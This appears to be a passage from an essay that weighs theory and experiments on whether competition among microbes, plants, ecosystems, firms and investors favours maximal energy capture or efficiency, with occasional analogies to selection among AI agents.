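Suppose glucose and lactose each flow into a chemostat at 10 units an hour, and the flow replaces the contents once an hour. Without cells, each sugar would settle at 10 units. A million cells need 7 units of sugar an hour, in any combination, to replace their losses. Each hour, a million generalist cells capture 1 unit of glucose for every unit of glucose in the vessel and 0.25 units of lactose for every unit of lactose. Generalists living alone leave 5 units of glucose and 8 of lactose in the vessel, so a million of them capture the 5 + 2 = 7 units an hour that they need.

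If we now add specialists that can't eat lactose but capture 1.75 units of glucose an hour for every unit present, a million of them at first get 8.75 units an hour. That is more than the 7 they need, so they multiply until the glucose falls to 4 units. A million generalists then get only 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 units an hour, and they die out. Total consumption falls from 7 units an hour to 6, because nobody eats the lactose anymore. The distance measure that Marsland and colleagues use for chemostats still rises, from about 2.2 to 3.2, because it gives extra weight to a resource that consumers have nearly exhausted.

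When there is more than one resource, the winner can thus have a lower population uptake than the loser. To win, a specialist only needs to be better at getting the resource that both types depend on most.

The principle of Marsland and colleagues also requires species to affect one another symmetrically, meaning that adding individuals of one slows the other's growth as much as the reverse, on some consistent measure of abundance. This condition fails when microbes release by-products that others eat, or when organisms need several nutrients at once, though adjusting the supply levels in the calculation can often make the principle hold again. In the second case, there may also be more than one stable outcome, so the order in which species arrive can determine which survive.

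In *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) found more generally that one can predict evolution by looking for the maximum of some quantity only when organisms and their environment affect each other in particularly simple ways. Anyone who claims that selection always maximizes some form of energy capture would therefore need to explain why those conditions hold so widely.

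### Fast and wasteful against slow and efficient

The chemostat example treated growth rate and yield as unrelated, but cells often have to trade one for the other. Yeast can ferment glucose quickly and get 2 molecules of ATP, the compound that powers most work in cells, from each molecule of sugar. It can also respire glucose more slowly and get 32, according to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior*. One reason for the tradeoff, according to *The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield*, is that a reaction that turned all its energy into product would not run at all. The same is true of the battery whose load equals its driving force.

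Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, modeled efficient and wasteful cells sharing a resource. In one version, a unit of the resource makes ten efficient cells or one wasteful cell. The simulation starts with efficient cells and later adds a very small number of wasteful ones. If the wasteful cells take in the resource fast enough to outgrow the efficient ones, they win, even though they form a much smaller population than the efficient cells did.

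For example, suppose 20 units of resource arrive each hour, cells eventually eat all of it, and 10 percent of cells die each hour. Efficient cells turn the supply into 200 new cells an hour, enough to sustain a population of 2,000. Wasteful cells produce only 20 an hour, enough to sustain 200. A wasteful cell can still invade an efficient population if it takes in more than ten times as much resource as an efficient cell does at the resource level that population leaves behind. The wasteful type then has the lower R*, so the R* rule also predicts that it wins.

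After the takeover, population uptake is still 20 units an hour, because the cells consume the entire supply, as they did before. Intake per cell has risen tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 units an hour, while the number of cells has fallen by 90 percent. Selection favors high intake per agent in this case, but only because the extra intake more than makes up for the waste.

The result changes when each group keeps its own supply, as with the two yeast strains in separate doughs. A pond of efficient cells holds ten times as many cells as a pond of wasteful ones, so it can send out ten times as many colonists when a new pond forms. Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore describe slow, efficient use of a resource as a form of cooperation that may evolve where populations are spread out in space. They argue that the high yield of respiration may also have helped single cells evolve into simple multicellular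 organisms.

### How separate the groups must be

In *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model*, Amado, Fernández and colleagues (2016) examined cases between one shared pool and complete isolation. In their simulations, a fixed amount of resource arrives at each step and is divided equally among groups of cells. Within a group, fast cells take more than efficient ones, in many runs ten times as much per cell. A cell divides when it has stored enough energy, and a group splits in two when it grows past a set size. The researchers put a single efficient cell into a population of fast ones and compared how often its descendants took over with how often those of a cell with no advantage or disadvantage would.

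When all the cells shared one pool, efficient cells did well only if they could also win a direct contest. When food per cell is scarce, one can predict the winner by multiplying relative intake by relative efficiency. A fast cell that takes in ten times as much food as an efficient cell but converts it 20 percent as well gets twice as much usable energy and wins. If it converts food only 5 percent as well, it gets half as much usable energy and loses. In a shared pool, selection in this model therefore favors useful power per cell, which depends on both intake and efficiency.

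When the cells lived in groups, efficient cells could succeed even where they would lose a direct contest. Small groups helped them most. When groups split at five cells, an efficient cell was in some cases about 60 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. Under another set of conditions, its advantage disappeared when groups could grow beyond about 17 cells. Small groups help because chance more often fills them entirely with efficient cells. A group like this has no fast cells to exploit it, and it can grow and split sooner.

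Amado and colleagues also let cells move between groups. A little movement made hardly any difference, but beyond a certain rate the efficient cells' chances dropped sharply to zero. The efficient cells' success also depends on the assumption that every group receives an equal share of the resource. If a group of fast cells could draw on its neighbors' share, the groups would again be competing for a shared pool, and the efficient cells would probably lose much of their protection.

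AI agents could face either arrangement. They share a pool if a company lets them all draw on the same chips, and are closer to separate groups if each project has a fixed compute budget. Fixed budgets would favor efficient agents only if the company also made more copies of the agents from projects that got more done with their budget.

### When there is little tradeoff

The contest between fast and efficient types matters only if a cell can't be both. Wortel, Noor and colleagues (2018), in *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield*, calculated the growth rate and yield of hundreds of ways in which the bacterium *E. coli* could run its metabolism. These are the results for four of them with plenty of glucose and oxygen:

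| Way of running the metabolism | Growth rate (per hour) | Yield (grams of cells per mole of carbon) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest growth | 0.739 | 18.6 |
| Compromise | 0.699 | 20.8 |
| Highest yield | 0.422 | 22.1 |
| Fermentation to lactate, without oxygen use | 0.258 | 2.1 |

The fastest option achieves 84 percent of the highest possible yield, so selection for speed would reduce efficiency only slightly. The most wasteful option in the table is also the slowest. When oxygen is scarce, however, the tradeoff between speed and efficiency becomes strong, and inefficient pathways allow growth two to three times as fast as efficient ones. Wortel and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff depends on the cell's chemistry and its surroundings. So one can't infer that the fastest grower will be wasteful without knowing which options it had. Microbial experiments on rate and yield have also given mixed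 results.

### Supplies that come and go

A fluctuating supply can allow fast and frugal types to coexist. In the chemostat example, A grows at 0.67 per hour and B at 0.48 when the resource level is 20. At a level of 2, A grows at 0.17 and B at 0.33. If food arrives in bursts, A grows faster just after each burst and B grows faster as the food runs low. When A is common, it uses up the food quickly, and the long lean period that follows helps B. When B is common, the food lasts longer, which helps A.

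The tradeoff between rate and yield can also let competitors coexist. *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* describes work on yeast in which this tradeoff was enough for a fast, wasteful strain and a slow, efficient one to persist together in a seasonal environment. Average intake over the year would predict the outcome poorly, because each strain depends on a different part of the season.

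### Trees and whole ecosystems

Trees are harder to model than microbes because they divide their energy among leaves, roots and wood. In "The R* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem", Ju and DeAngelis (2008) tested the R* rule against the maximum power principle, which they took to mean that the species with the highest energy intake has the greatest fitness. Their model trees competed for nutrients and light, and each strategy divided energy differently among the three parts.

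The winning strategy was neither the one that put the most energy into roots, which brought soil nutrients to the lowest level, nor the one with the highest energy intake. This is probably because a tree has to compete well enough for both light and nutrients. A tree that puts too much energy into roots ends up in the shade, while one that maximizes its intake when growing among its own kind may not be the best at taking light or nutrients from others. Dybzinski et al. (2011) also found that the most competitive way for trees to divide their growth isn't necessarily the one that makes them grow fastest in a stand of identical trees.

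Ju and DeAngelis's result comes from a short conference abstract about one model, so it shows that both rules can fail but not how often. They also noted that nearly all the support for the R* rule comes from microbes and other plankton. The maximum power principle would have the same problem if the trait that wins in a stirred vessel doesn't win in a forest.

The R* rule can reverse. Ju and DeAngelis (2010), in *Nutrient fluxes at the landscape level and the R* rule*, considered places where living processes draw in nutrients from the surrounding land at a rate proportional to the local biomass. If this effect is strong enough, the plants that produce the most biomass, which are roughly the best competitors, raise the local nutrient level to a maximum instead of lowering it to a minimum. In effect, they increase their own supply, much like the organisms in Lotka's argument that tap a source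 no others are using.

Models in which plants evolve, rather than only compete as existing species, also give mixed results. Boudsocq, Barot and Loeuille (2010), in *Evolution of nutrient acquisition*, assumed that plants that take up nutrients better die sooner. Evolution could then lead to different levels of uptake ability, but it always lowered the amount of nutrient available, as Tilman's theory predicts. In a spatial model from another paper with the same main title, evolution does not minimize the nutrient when plants compete both locally and across a region. There, richer ecosystems select for plants that acquire a lot and conserve little, while poorer ones favor more economical plants.

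These contests don't necessarily increase the energy flow through the whole ecosystem. In *Consumers as Maximizers of Matter and Energy-Flow in Ecosystems*, Loreau (1995) worked out when consumers such as grazing animals increase it. The animals have to recycle nutrients sufficiently faster than uneaten plants would, the ecosystem has to contain enough nutrients, and the animals must not eat too much. Loreau thought stable natural ecosystems usually meet these conditions.

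But a plant that helps raise the total flow doesn't necessarily spread. Loreau and colleagues compared plants that tolerate grazing with plants that resist it. Grazing on tolerant plants can fertilize the soil for all the plants, so the resistant ones benefit without being eaten and are expected to displace the tolerant ones. Tolerant plants can win if resistance has serious enough drawbacks, or if they grow in clumps and the animals return nutrients close to where they graze. As with the efficient cells, a type that increases the total can spread if enough of the benefit goes to others of its type.

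The models link the following traits to different conditions of supply:

| Supply | Trait that selection favors | Consequence for energy capture |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Highest net growth rate | Waste doesn't matter, but intake helps only if it speeds growth or prevents deaths |
| One resource at a constant rate, in a shared pool | Lowest R* | The winner's population uptake is at least as high as the loser's; its intake per agent may be higher or lower |
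| Several resources at constant rates | Ability to grow on what the established types leave | Total uptake can rise or fall |
| Alternating plenty and scarcity | Fast growth in plenty, low needs in scarcity | Fast and frugal types can coexist |
| A separate supply for each small group | High yield | Lower intake per agent, but more agents |
| Nutrients and light, for trees | A division of energy suited to both contests | The winner may have neither the lowest R* nor the highest intake |
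| Nutrients that local biomass draws in | High biomass production | The winner enlarges its own supply |

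## Tests on living organisms in the laboratory and the field

Only experiments can show whether the competitors that models predict will win actually do. Few researchers have run experiments to test the maximum power principle itself. Chapman and colleagues started with 520 papers that cited either Lotka or Odum and Pinkerton, and found only 11 ecological studies that tested the principle, many of which relied on computer models. None of the studies that cited Odum and Pinkerton plotted power against efficiency, although that curve is central to their argument. Glazier notes that even Hall and McWhirter, who support the principle, consider it inadequately tested. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from experiments that biologists ran for other reasons, such as finding out why bacteria waste food.

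A convincing test would measure each type's power before letting the types compete, then check whether the more powerful type took over. It would also include contests in which power and some other trait, such as the ability to live on very little food, predict different winners.

### Competition between protists

The ecologist John DeLong came closest to such a test in *The maximum power principle predicts the outcomes of two-species competition experiments* (2008). He reanalyzed three sets of experiments on protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms such as amoebas. When one species drove out another, the winner was the one whose population had the higher power when it lived alone. All ten trials ended in the state with the highest power available.

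The biologist G. F. Gause ran the best-known experiments of this kind. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* describes how Gause kept three species of the protist *Paramecium* in tubes of liquid containing bacteria and yeast. Each species grew to a stable population when kept alone. *P. caudatum* died out when kept with *P. aurelia*, which also fed mainly on floating bacteria, but it coexisted with *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast.

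Experiments like these record the number of individuals but not their energy use, so researchers have to estimate a population's power by multiplying that number by an estimate of what each individual uses. Suppose that a tube can support 200 individuals of a small species that use 1 unit of energy an hour each, or 60 of a large species that use 4. The populations use 200 and 240 units an hour, so the principle predicts that the large species will win, while a prediction based on numbers alone would favor the small one. Only contests like this, in which the less numerous species uses more energy in total, can separate the effect of power from that of abundance. If both species use about the same energy per individual, the more powerful population is also the more numerous one, and its victory would fit both predictions.

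Estimates of this kind also contain an error that is hard to correct afterward. Individuals in dense populations tend to have slower metabolisms, so a figure for energy use from uncrowded individuals will overstate how fast the population in a crowded tube uses energy.

DeLong's result is only partly circular. The prediction of which species would win could have been wrong, because it was based on figures from populations living alone. The finding about final states adds less than it seems to. Once one species has driven out the other, the winner grows to roughly the numbers it reached alone. If it was also the more powerful species when alone, the tube has to end in the higher-power state.

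Another, simpler explanation for coexistence is that species specialize on different parts of a resource, so together they take up more of it than either could alone. DeLong and Vasseur summarize this classic account in later work on protists. A tube with one species that eats bacteria and another that eats yeast would have the highest total power for this reason, even if selection had no general tendency to raise power.

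Ten correct predictions out of ten are weaker evidence than they seem, because trials that share species and food are not independent. A species that beats another in one tube will probably beat it in the next. If the trials were independent and each could end in three ways, with either species alone or both together, random guesses would get all ten right about once in 59,000 attempts, but the true chance is much higher.

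The R* rule also predicts many of the same winners, because the type that leaves the least food uneaten usually has the highest population uptake. DeLong's analysis therefore supports the claim that winners tend to have high population uptake, but it doesn't show that high uptake made them win. It also provides little evidence about intake per agent, which can be low even when the population's total uptake is high.

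### Microcosms that influence their own light

DeLong compared species, whereas Odum was more interested in whole ecosystems. Cai, Montague and Davis (2006), in *The maximum power principle*, tested the prediction that ecosystem designs persist if they capture a previously untapped source of energy. They kept communities of plankton in small vessels and let the pH of the water determine how long the lights stayed on. Algae make water less acidic when they take up carbon dioxide for photosynthesis, so each community could change its own supply of light. The researchers compared these communities with others in controlled, replicated trials.

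This experiment tests Lotka's argument about unused energy, because a community can capture more light without taking it from another community. It also tests the whole-system claim better than a contest between two species does. But greater light capture in the pH-controlled vessels would not by itself show that selection favored energy capture.

The vessels have no offspring, however, so selection can act only among the organisms inside them. An alga that triggers more light supplies it to every other alga in the vessel, including those that did nothing to trigger it. It will spread only if it also outgrows them, just as a plant whose tolerance of grazing fertilizes its neighbors will spread only if it outgrows those neighbors. The community might therefore gain light as a side effect of some alga growing well for other reasons. Testing for selection among whole communities would require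 starting new vessels from those that had captured the most light and checking whether the new vessels also captured more light.

### Shared flasks and separate droplets

In the models of fast and efficient cells, the fast type wins when all the cells share one supply, while the efficient type can win if each small group has its own. Biologists have tested this more directly in *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used to make cheese, and found much the same pattern.

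The experimenters dilute a culture and divide it into millions of tiny droplets of nutrient liquid surrounded by oil. They dilute it enough that nearly every droplet receives one cell or none. Each founding cell multiplies in its droplet until its descendants have used up the nutrients. The experimenters then merge the droplets, mix the cells and use a sample of them to start new droplets. The more descendants a cell leaves in its droplet, the more droplets those descendants will found in the next round.

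Suppose a fast strain grows at 1.0 per hour and makes 40 cells from the food in one droplet, while a thrifty strain grows at 0.8 per hour and makes 60. If equal numbers of both share a flask and the fast strain multiplies a hundredfold before the food runs out, the thrifty strain multiplies only about fortyfold. After ten rounds in fresh flasks, the fast strain outnumbers the thrifty one by about 10,000 to 1. In droplets, the thrifty strain makes 50 percent more cells than the fast strain each round, so after ten rounds it outnumbers the fast strain by about 58 to 1.

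*Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli* (Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiment that selected for yield in this way. The *Lactococcus* mutants that took over turned their sugar into a mixture of products, which gave them more energy than their ancestors got by turning almost all of it into lactic acid. The mutants grew more slowly but produced more cells and more living matter from the same food.

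McCully, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, competed two existing *Lactococcus* strains against each other: a fast-growing strain and a mutant without a gene for making lactic acid, which grew more slowly but used its food more efficiently. The mutant survived an antibiotic that killed the other strain, so the researchers could count it by spreading samples on plates with and without the antibiotic. The fast strain has the advantage in a shared flask, but the mutant increased its share of the population in the double-emulsion droplets.

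The droplet result contradicts two versions of the claim that selection favors energy capture, because the thrifty strain wins with both a lower intake and a lower useful power per cell. A cell's intake equals its growth rate divided by its yield, so in the example above a thrifty cell takes in food only about half as fast as a fast cell. If cells of both strains contain the same amount of energy, a thrifty cell also puts 20 percent less energy per hour into new cells. As the thrifty strain spreads, its population's uptake rises because it occupies more droplets, but the two strains' combined uptake stays about the same, since either would have eaten all the food in each droplet.

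Droplets can benefit slow growers other than *Lactococcus*. McCully and colleagues grew bacteria from human stool in both arrangements. In the droplets, *Phascolarctobacterium faecium*, which is hard to isolate by ordinary methods, rose from 0.8 percent of the community to 17.8 percent. *Methanobrevibacter smithii*, which produces methane, rose from about 0.4 percent to 6.0 percent and grew significantly in four of six trials. This shows that slow growers do better when fast ones can't take their food, but not that the successful species were especially efficient. The droplets might also have protected them from harmful substances that their neighbors released.

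The droplets also remove almost all time pressure, because the experimenters wait until the cells have eaten everything. If they merged the droplets after an hour, the fast strain would have made more cells and would win again. Most laboratory evolution takes place in shared vessels, and *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* suggests that selection for yield is probably uncommon in such experiments. But Rabbers and colleagues point out that many microbes in nature live in patches where a burst of food is followed by starvation. The droplets resemble these conditions if neighbors can't easily reach the same patch.

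### Higher yield without less waste in *E. coli*

Rabbers and colleagues expected droplets to make the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* less wasteful as well. When *E. coli* has plenty of glucose, it releases much of the carbon as acetate instead of extracting all the available energy, even when it has enough oxygen to do so. Biologists call this overflow metabolism and usually explain it as a loss of efficiency in exchange for faster growth, so it should decline once speed no longer matters.

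The researchers took the bacteria through 53 rounds of growth in droplets, or roughly 300 generations. They then measured 90 of the resulting lines and studied one of them in detail. Compared with its ancestor, this strain had changed as follows:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of cells from the same glucose | 23% higher |
| Total living matter, by four measures | 9–13% higher |
| Volume of each cell | 11% lower |
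| Growth rate on glucose | 39% higher |
| Acetate released per unit of glucose | No significant change |

About half of the gain in cell numbers came from making more living matter, and the other half from dividing it into smaller cells. The researchers put the strain through another 25 rounds, but all 15 lines they tested afterward still released acetate.

Unlike *Lactococcus*, *E. coli* can consume its own waste product, acetate. It switches to acetate once the glucose is gone, so it uses the released carbon later instead of losing it. During this second phase, the cells also shrink to less than half their volume on glucose. Because a parent doesn't have to double in size before it divides, a small amount of new living matter produces many new cells.

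Selection in the droplets favored producing more cells, but cell number turned out to be a poor measure of metabolic efficiency. AI developers could face a similar problem if they keep whichever agents complete the most tasks per dollar. They might get agents that use compute more efficiently, or just agents that split the same work into smaller tasks.

In a mathematical model by Rabbers and colleagues, cells that release some acetate also have higher fitness than cells that respire all their glucose. The model defines fitness as growth divided by the time taken to use up the food, which makes sense for microbes that compete through cycles of feast and famine. This measure is less suitable for the droplets, where finishing early brings no benefit. The model therefore plausibly explains why overflow metabolism evolved, but the cells' ability to eat the acetate later probably explains more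 of the droplet result.

The increase in growth rate is surprising, since growing faster gave no advantage in the droplets. It came partly from a mutation that repaired a known defect in the laboratory strain, which had left the bacteria short of a building block for DNA and RNA. The repair also raised their yield. If the strain's yield on glucose rose by about as much as its overall yield, each gram of cells must have taken in glucose roughly a quarter faster than before. Selection for yield thus lowered the intake rate in *Lactococcus* but probably raised it in *E. coli*. The *E. coli* figures come from one strain and include the effect of the repair, so they may not be typical of bacteria that are already well adapted.

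### Algae that evolved in crowded conditions

Selection among organisms that share resources can also increase how much the whole population produces. In *Evolution Under Competition Increases Population Production by Reducing the Density‐Dependence*, Briddon, Estevens and Ghedini (2025) let four species of marine algae evolve for four and a half months, or about 120 generations. They kept the algae in membrane bags that let nutrients through but kept cells in. Some beakers held four bags of the same species, while others held one bag of each species. Once a week the researchers moved part of each population to a new bag with fresh nutrients, so the algae alternated between relative plenty and crowding.

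After 9 and 17 weeks, the researchers moved samples to separate flasks, gave them four days to lose any temporary effects of their previous surroundings, and measured how they grew. All three species that remained in the analysis had evolved to produce a greater total volume of cells, some with more cells and others with larger ones. The overall result was the same whether the algae had shared a beaker with their own species or with others.

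The change is easiest to understand from a simple equation for growth in a crowd:

growth rate per individual = r − αN

Here r is the growth rate without crowding, N is the size of the population, and α is the amount by which each additional individual slows the growth of the rest. Growth stops when N = r/α. With r = 1 per day and α = 0.001, the population stops growing at 1,000. If α falls to 0.0008, it stops at 1,250, although r is unchanged. The algae evolved to be less sensitive to crowding, apparently without lowering their maximum growth rate.

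Briddon and colleagues also measured photosynthesis and respiration, so they could calculate how much energy the algae had left after upkeep. Under crowded conditions, cells from the later samples had more of this net energy. Net energy is close to useful power, and few evolution experiments have measured anything like it directly. Selection for useful power fits the finding better than selection for intake does, because photosynthesis and respiration both changed and the benefit came from the difference between them.

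But the experiment can't show how much of the change was due to competition. It had no uncrowded group for comparison, so the algae may partly have been adapting to the lamps, the bags or the nutrient mix. The main comparison, between weeks 9 and 17, also leaves out any changes in the first 60 generations.

The fourth species, *Nannochloropsis granulata*, began to decline after week 7, especially in the mixed beakers. The researchers reasonably excluded it from the analysis because too little of it remained for the final measurements. But it was the only species to lose the contest, so it would have been useful to know whether it captured less energy than the others.

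### A forest on a mountainside

Field studies cover longer periods and more natural conditions, but they make it harder to tell what caused a pattern. Harris, Hall and Lugo (2013), in *A test of the maximum power hypothesis along an elevational gradient*, studied forest at different elevations in the Luquillo Mountains of Puerto Rico. They compared net production (photosynthesis minus the energy the plants spend on respiration) with efficiency (net production as a share of total photosynthesis). Net production was highest at intermediate elevations and, as Glazier reports, at intermediate efficiencies, which matches the shape of Odum and Pinkerton's curve.

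This is weaker support than it appears, because net production is part of both measures. By definition, net production equals total photosynthesis multiplied by efficiency. Suppose cooler air higher up reduces respiration while clouds reduce photosynthesis. A low site might have 30 units of photosynthesis at 30 percent efficiency, a middle site 24 units at 50 percent, and a high site 12 units at 70 percent. Net production would then be 9, 12 and 8.4 units, peaking at the middle site without any competition between plants.

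Trees near the summit don't compete with trees at the bottom, so the principle predicts which trees will take over at each elevation, not which elevation will be the most productive. A stronger test would be to plant several species together at each elevation and see whether those with the highest net production displace the others.

Other field data in Glazier's review are mixed and show no general rule that ecosystems give up efficiency to gain power. Odum found a similar peak in algal communities under different levels of light. In lakes, the share of algal production that reaches the tiny animals that feed on algae tends to fall as the lake becomes more productive, which also suggests a tradeoff. But in the Atlantic Ocean the share passed on to animals rises with productivity, and in a range of forests net production is a roughly constant share of total photosynthesis.

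### Energy revolutions in the history of life

The evidence covering the longest period is that life and human societies have found ways to use more energy over time, as the principle predicts. *Revolutions in energy input and material cycling in Earth history and human history* (Lenton, Pichler and Weisz, 2016) identifies several large steps. The first was photosynthesis that did not produce oxygen, then came photosynthesis that did, and then plants spread over land. The human steps were the use of fire, farming and the Industrial Revolution.

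This history fits Lotka's argument that organisms able to tap an unused source of energy will spread. Photosynthesis that splits water freed organisms from depending on scarcer materials, so they could grow in many more places. But the history could fit his argument even if selection for energy capture did not produce it.

The trend may instead reflect where life began. If the earliest organisms captured very little energy, later ones could hardly capture less, and even random variation would eventually produce some that captured more. Total energy capture would rise as these organisms moved into unused places, without their outcompeting others. Bacteria that live on very little energy still exist in huge numbers, so high-energy life has added to low-energy life more than it has replaced it.

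A list of energy revolutions includes only increases, so it leaves out the many parasites, sloths and cave fish whose ancestors probably led more energetic lives. To test whether selection favors greater energy capture, researchers would have to count how often lineages moved in each direction and measure how well they did afterward. There is also only one biosphere, so nobody can compare it with rivals that captured less energy and died out.

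For the human steps, it also matters whose energy is increasing. Gianinetti argues that people have greatly raised the power of their own species while lowering the power and stability of the rest of the biosphere. A farmer who clears a forest may gain a lot of food energy even if the field captures less sunlight over a year than the trees did. Human practices also spread through imitation, trade and conquest, as well as through some people having more children than others. Fossil fuel use could therefore spread because people wanted heat and transport, whether or not those who burned the most had the most descendants.

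Rising energy use in an ecosystem can fit principles other than maximum energy capture. In *Testing MacArthur's minimisation principle*, Ghedini, Loreau and colleagues examine the prediction that communities waste less energy as they develop. A young forest that fills in its gaps will capture more light each year and leave less unused, so both principles would predict the same trend.

To demonstrate selection for energy capture, researchers would need to show that differences in capture within a population meet Lewontin's three conditions, then watch the variants that capture more become common. The experiments with bacteria come much closer to this than any historical trend does.

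### Where the laboratory results conflict

The experimental results differ most clearly on whether organisms must grow more slowly to become more efficient. As their yields rose, *Lactococcus* grew more slowly and *E. coli* grew faster. This may be partly because the two had different starting points.

*The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield* proposes that growth rate and yield rise together when food is very scarce, but trade off against each other when it is more plentiful. The first part follows from the cost of upkeep, as in the example of the young animal that grows more efficiently when it eats more. If a cell could turn food into living matter at a yield of G without any upkeep, its actual yield Y is given by

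1/Y = 1/G + m/μ

where m is the food each gram of cells needs per hour to stay alive and μ is the growth rate. With G = 0.5 and m = 0.05, cells growing at 0.05 per hour have a yield of 0.33. At 0.5 per hour their yield is 0.48. At higher growth rates other forms of waste become more important, such as the release of half-used products, and yield starts to fall again.

Observations of *E. coli* support both possibilities. Over part of its temperature range, growth speeds up and yield falls as the temperature rises. Researchers have also found tradeoffs between rate and yield among members of the same *E. coli* population, but not when they compared different populations. A population that has accumulated defects or is still new to its environment can improve both rate and yield, whereas one near its limits may improve one only by reducing the other. This would explain why repairing a mutation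 made Rabbers and colleagues' bacteria both faster and more efficient, though nobody has shown that it explains why they differed from *Lactococcus*.

The results also conflict over which kind of energy capture succeeds. When competitors share a supply, the winner often has a high uptake across its whole population, as in the protist trials, or a high intake per cell, as with the fast strain of *Lactococcus*. But that strain loses its advantage when each cell has its own supply, even though its chemistry hasn't changed. The laboratory evidence therefore supports the claim that a shared, temporary supply favors rapid capture if the faster type doesn't waste too much of what it takes. It doesn't show that selection generally favors organisms with the highest intake, and the *E. coli* experiment shows that selecting for yield instead can still leave a wasteful metabolism in place.

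## What market competition selects for among firms and investors

Markets are probably the closest existing parallel to selection among AI agents. The organisms in the experiments above inherited their traits mainly through genes, which neither firms nor AI agents have. Firms still compete for customers and capital, and the successful ones expand while others close. The parallel is especially close because many agents will stay in use only as long as somebody earns or saves money by running them.

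### Profit as the condition for survival

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended. Economists therefore, in his view, don't need to assume that firms maximize profit, an assumption they once defended as a description of what owners try to do. He objected that no firm can follow this rule, because nobody knows in advance what each choice will earn.

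Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, because travelers on the other roads will run out of gas. If the stations moved to another road, the traffic would shift there even though no traveler had switched roads.

He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that already use little labor relative to machinery will still have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them will survive, and the average firm will use less labor. The argument also applies to energy. When its price rises, firms that need little of it gain an advantage even if none of them is trying to save any.

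To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, so a wasteful firm can survive if the others are more wasteful. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. Like Lotka, he recognized that selection can only work on variants that exist.

Long survival is also weak evidence that a firm did anything right. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A century-old company that uses a lot of energy may also owe its age to luck. Crediting its energy use would require knowing how many similar companies failed.

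### Routines and retained earnings

Alchian thought that in markets, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. Firms copy the visible habits of successful rivals, such as their markups and advertising policies. Some copy badly and accidentally find an improvement, which others then copy. Imitation is a looser form of inheritance than cell division because an imitator often can't tell which habits made a rival successful.

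In the theory Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter set out in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, firms keep using routines, which are established ways of doing things such as setting prices or deciding when to replace a machine. A routine can outlast the employees who perform it, and a growing firm applies its routines on a larger scale. The mix of routines in an industry therefore changes as some firms outgrow others.

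In Nelson and Winter's model, firms grow through retained earnings, the profit they keep and reinvest. The economists Blume and Easley explain in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that the model holds prices fixed and gives all firms the same technology. Under those assumptions, the most profitable firms accumulate earnings fastest and eventually dominate.

Fixed prices are a strong assumption, since growing firms usually affect the prices they pay. Suppose a high-energy factory makes a bicycle frame with 2 units of energy and $20 of other inputs, while a low-energy factory uses 1 unit of energy and $26 of other inputs. If energy costs $5 a unit, the high-energy factory's frame costs $30 and the low-energy factory's costs $31, so high-energy factories expand. But if their expansion raises the price of energy to $8, their frames cost $36 and the low-energy factory's cost $34. The industry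 could settle on a mixture of the two at an energy price of $6, where both kinds of frame cost $32.

In earlier work on firms that reinvest their earnings, Blume and Easley found that such price changes can make the ranking of firms by profit depend on how much capital each type already holds. As a result, the process might not settle down, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

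Maximizing expected profit is also not always the best way for a firm to survive. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends will pay out whatever it holds above a certain level. Because its reserves never exceed that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. A firm that keeps larger reserves pays its owners less on average but is more likely to last.

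### Investors who save more or predict better

Selection among investors is easier to analyze than selection among firms, because an investor's success can be measured by wealth alone. An investor who keeps a share s of their wealth each period and earns a return r on it multiplies their wealth by s(1 + r).

Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but a saver retains 98 percent of their wealth each period and a spender retains 95 percent. The return cancels out when we compare them, so after 50 periods the saver has

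(0.98/0.95)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.7

times as much as the spender. After 150 periods, the saver holds about 99 percent of their combined wealth. With a return of 4 percent, the saver's wealth rises to 2.6 times its starting value in the first 50 periods, while the spender's falls to 0.55 times. The spender would need a return of about 7.3 percent just to keep up.

At first, the spender consumes two and a half times as much as the saver. After about 30 periods, the saver is rich enough to consume more than the spender in total, though still a smaller share. Reinvestment resembles what Van Valen called expansive energy, the part of an organism's energy budget that is left for growth. In this example, high consumption can result from success but doesn't cause it.

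Better predictions can also make an investor's wealth grow faster. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth, save the same share of it, and repeatedly bet on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The first knows this and divides each bet 60–40 between heads and tails, while the second thinks the coin is fair and divides each bet 50–50. Whatever the payout odds, heads multiplies the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the first investor is about 7.5 times as rich as the second.

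Betting everything on heads at even odds gives the highest expected winnings, since heads is more likely, but the first tails would wipe the investor out. Blume and Easley therefore distinguish expected return from the expected growth rate of wealth, which determines who ends up wealthier in repeated betting. An investor with mistaken beliefs can earn a higher average return by taking extra risk and still fail to survive.

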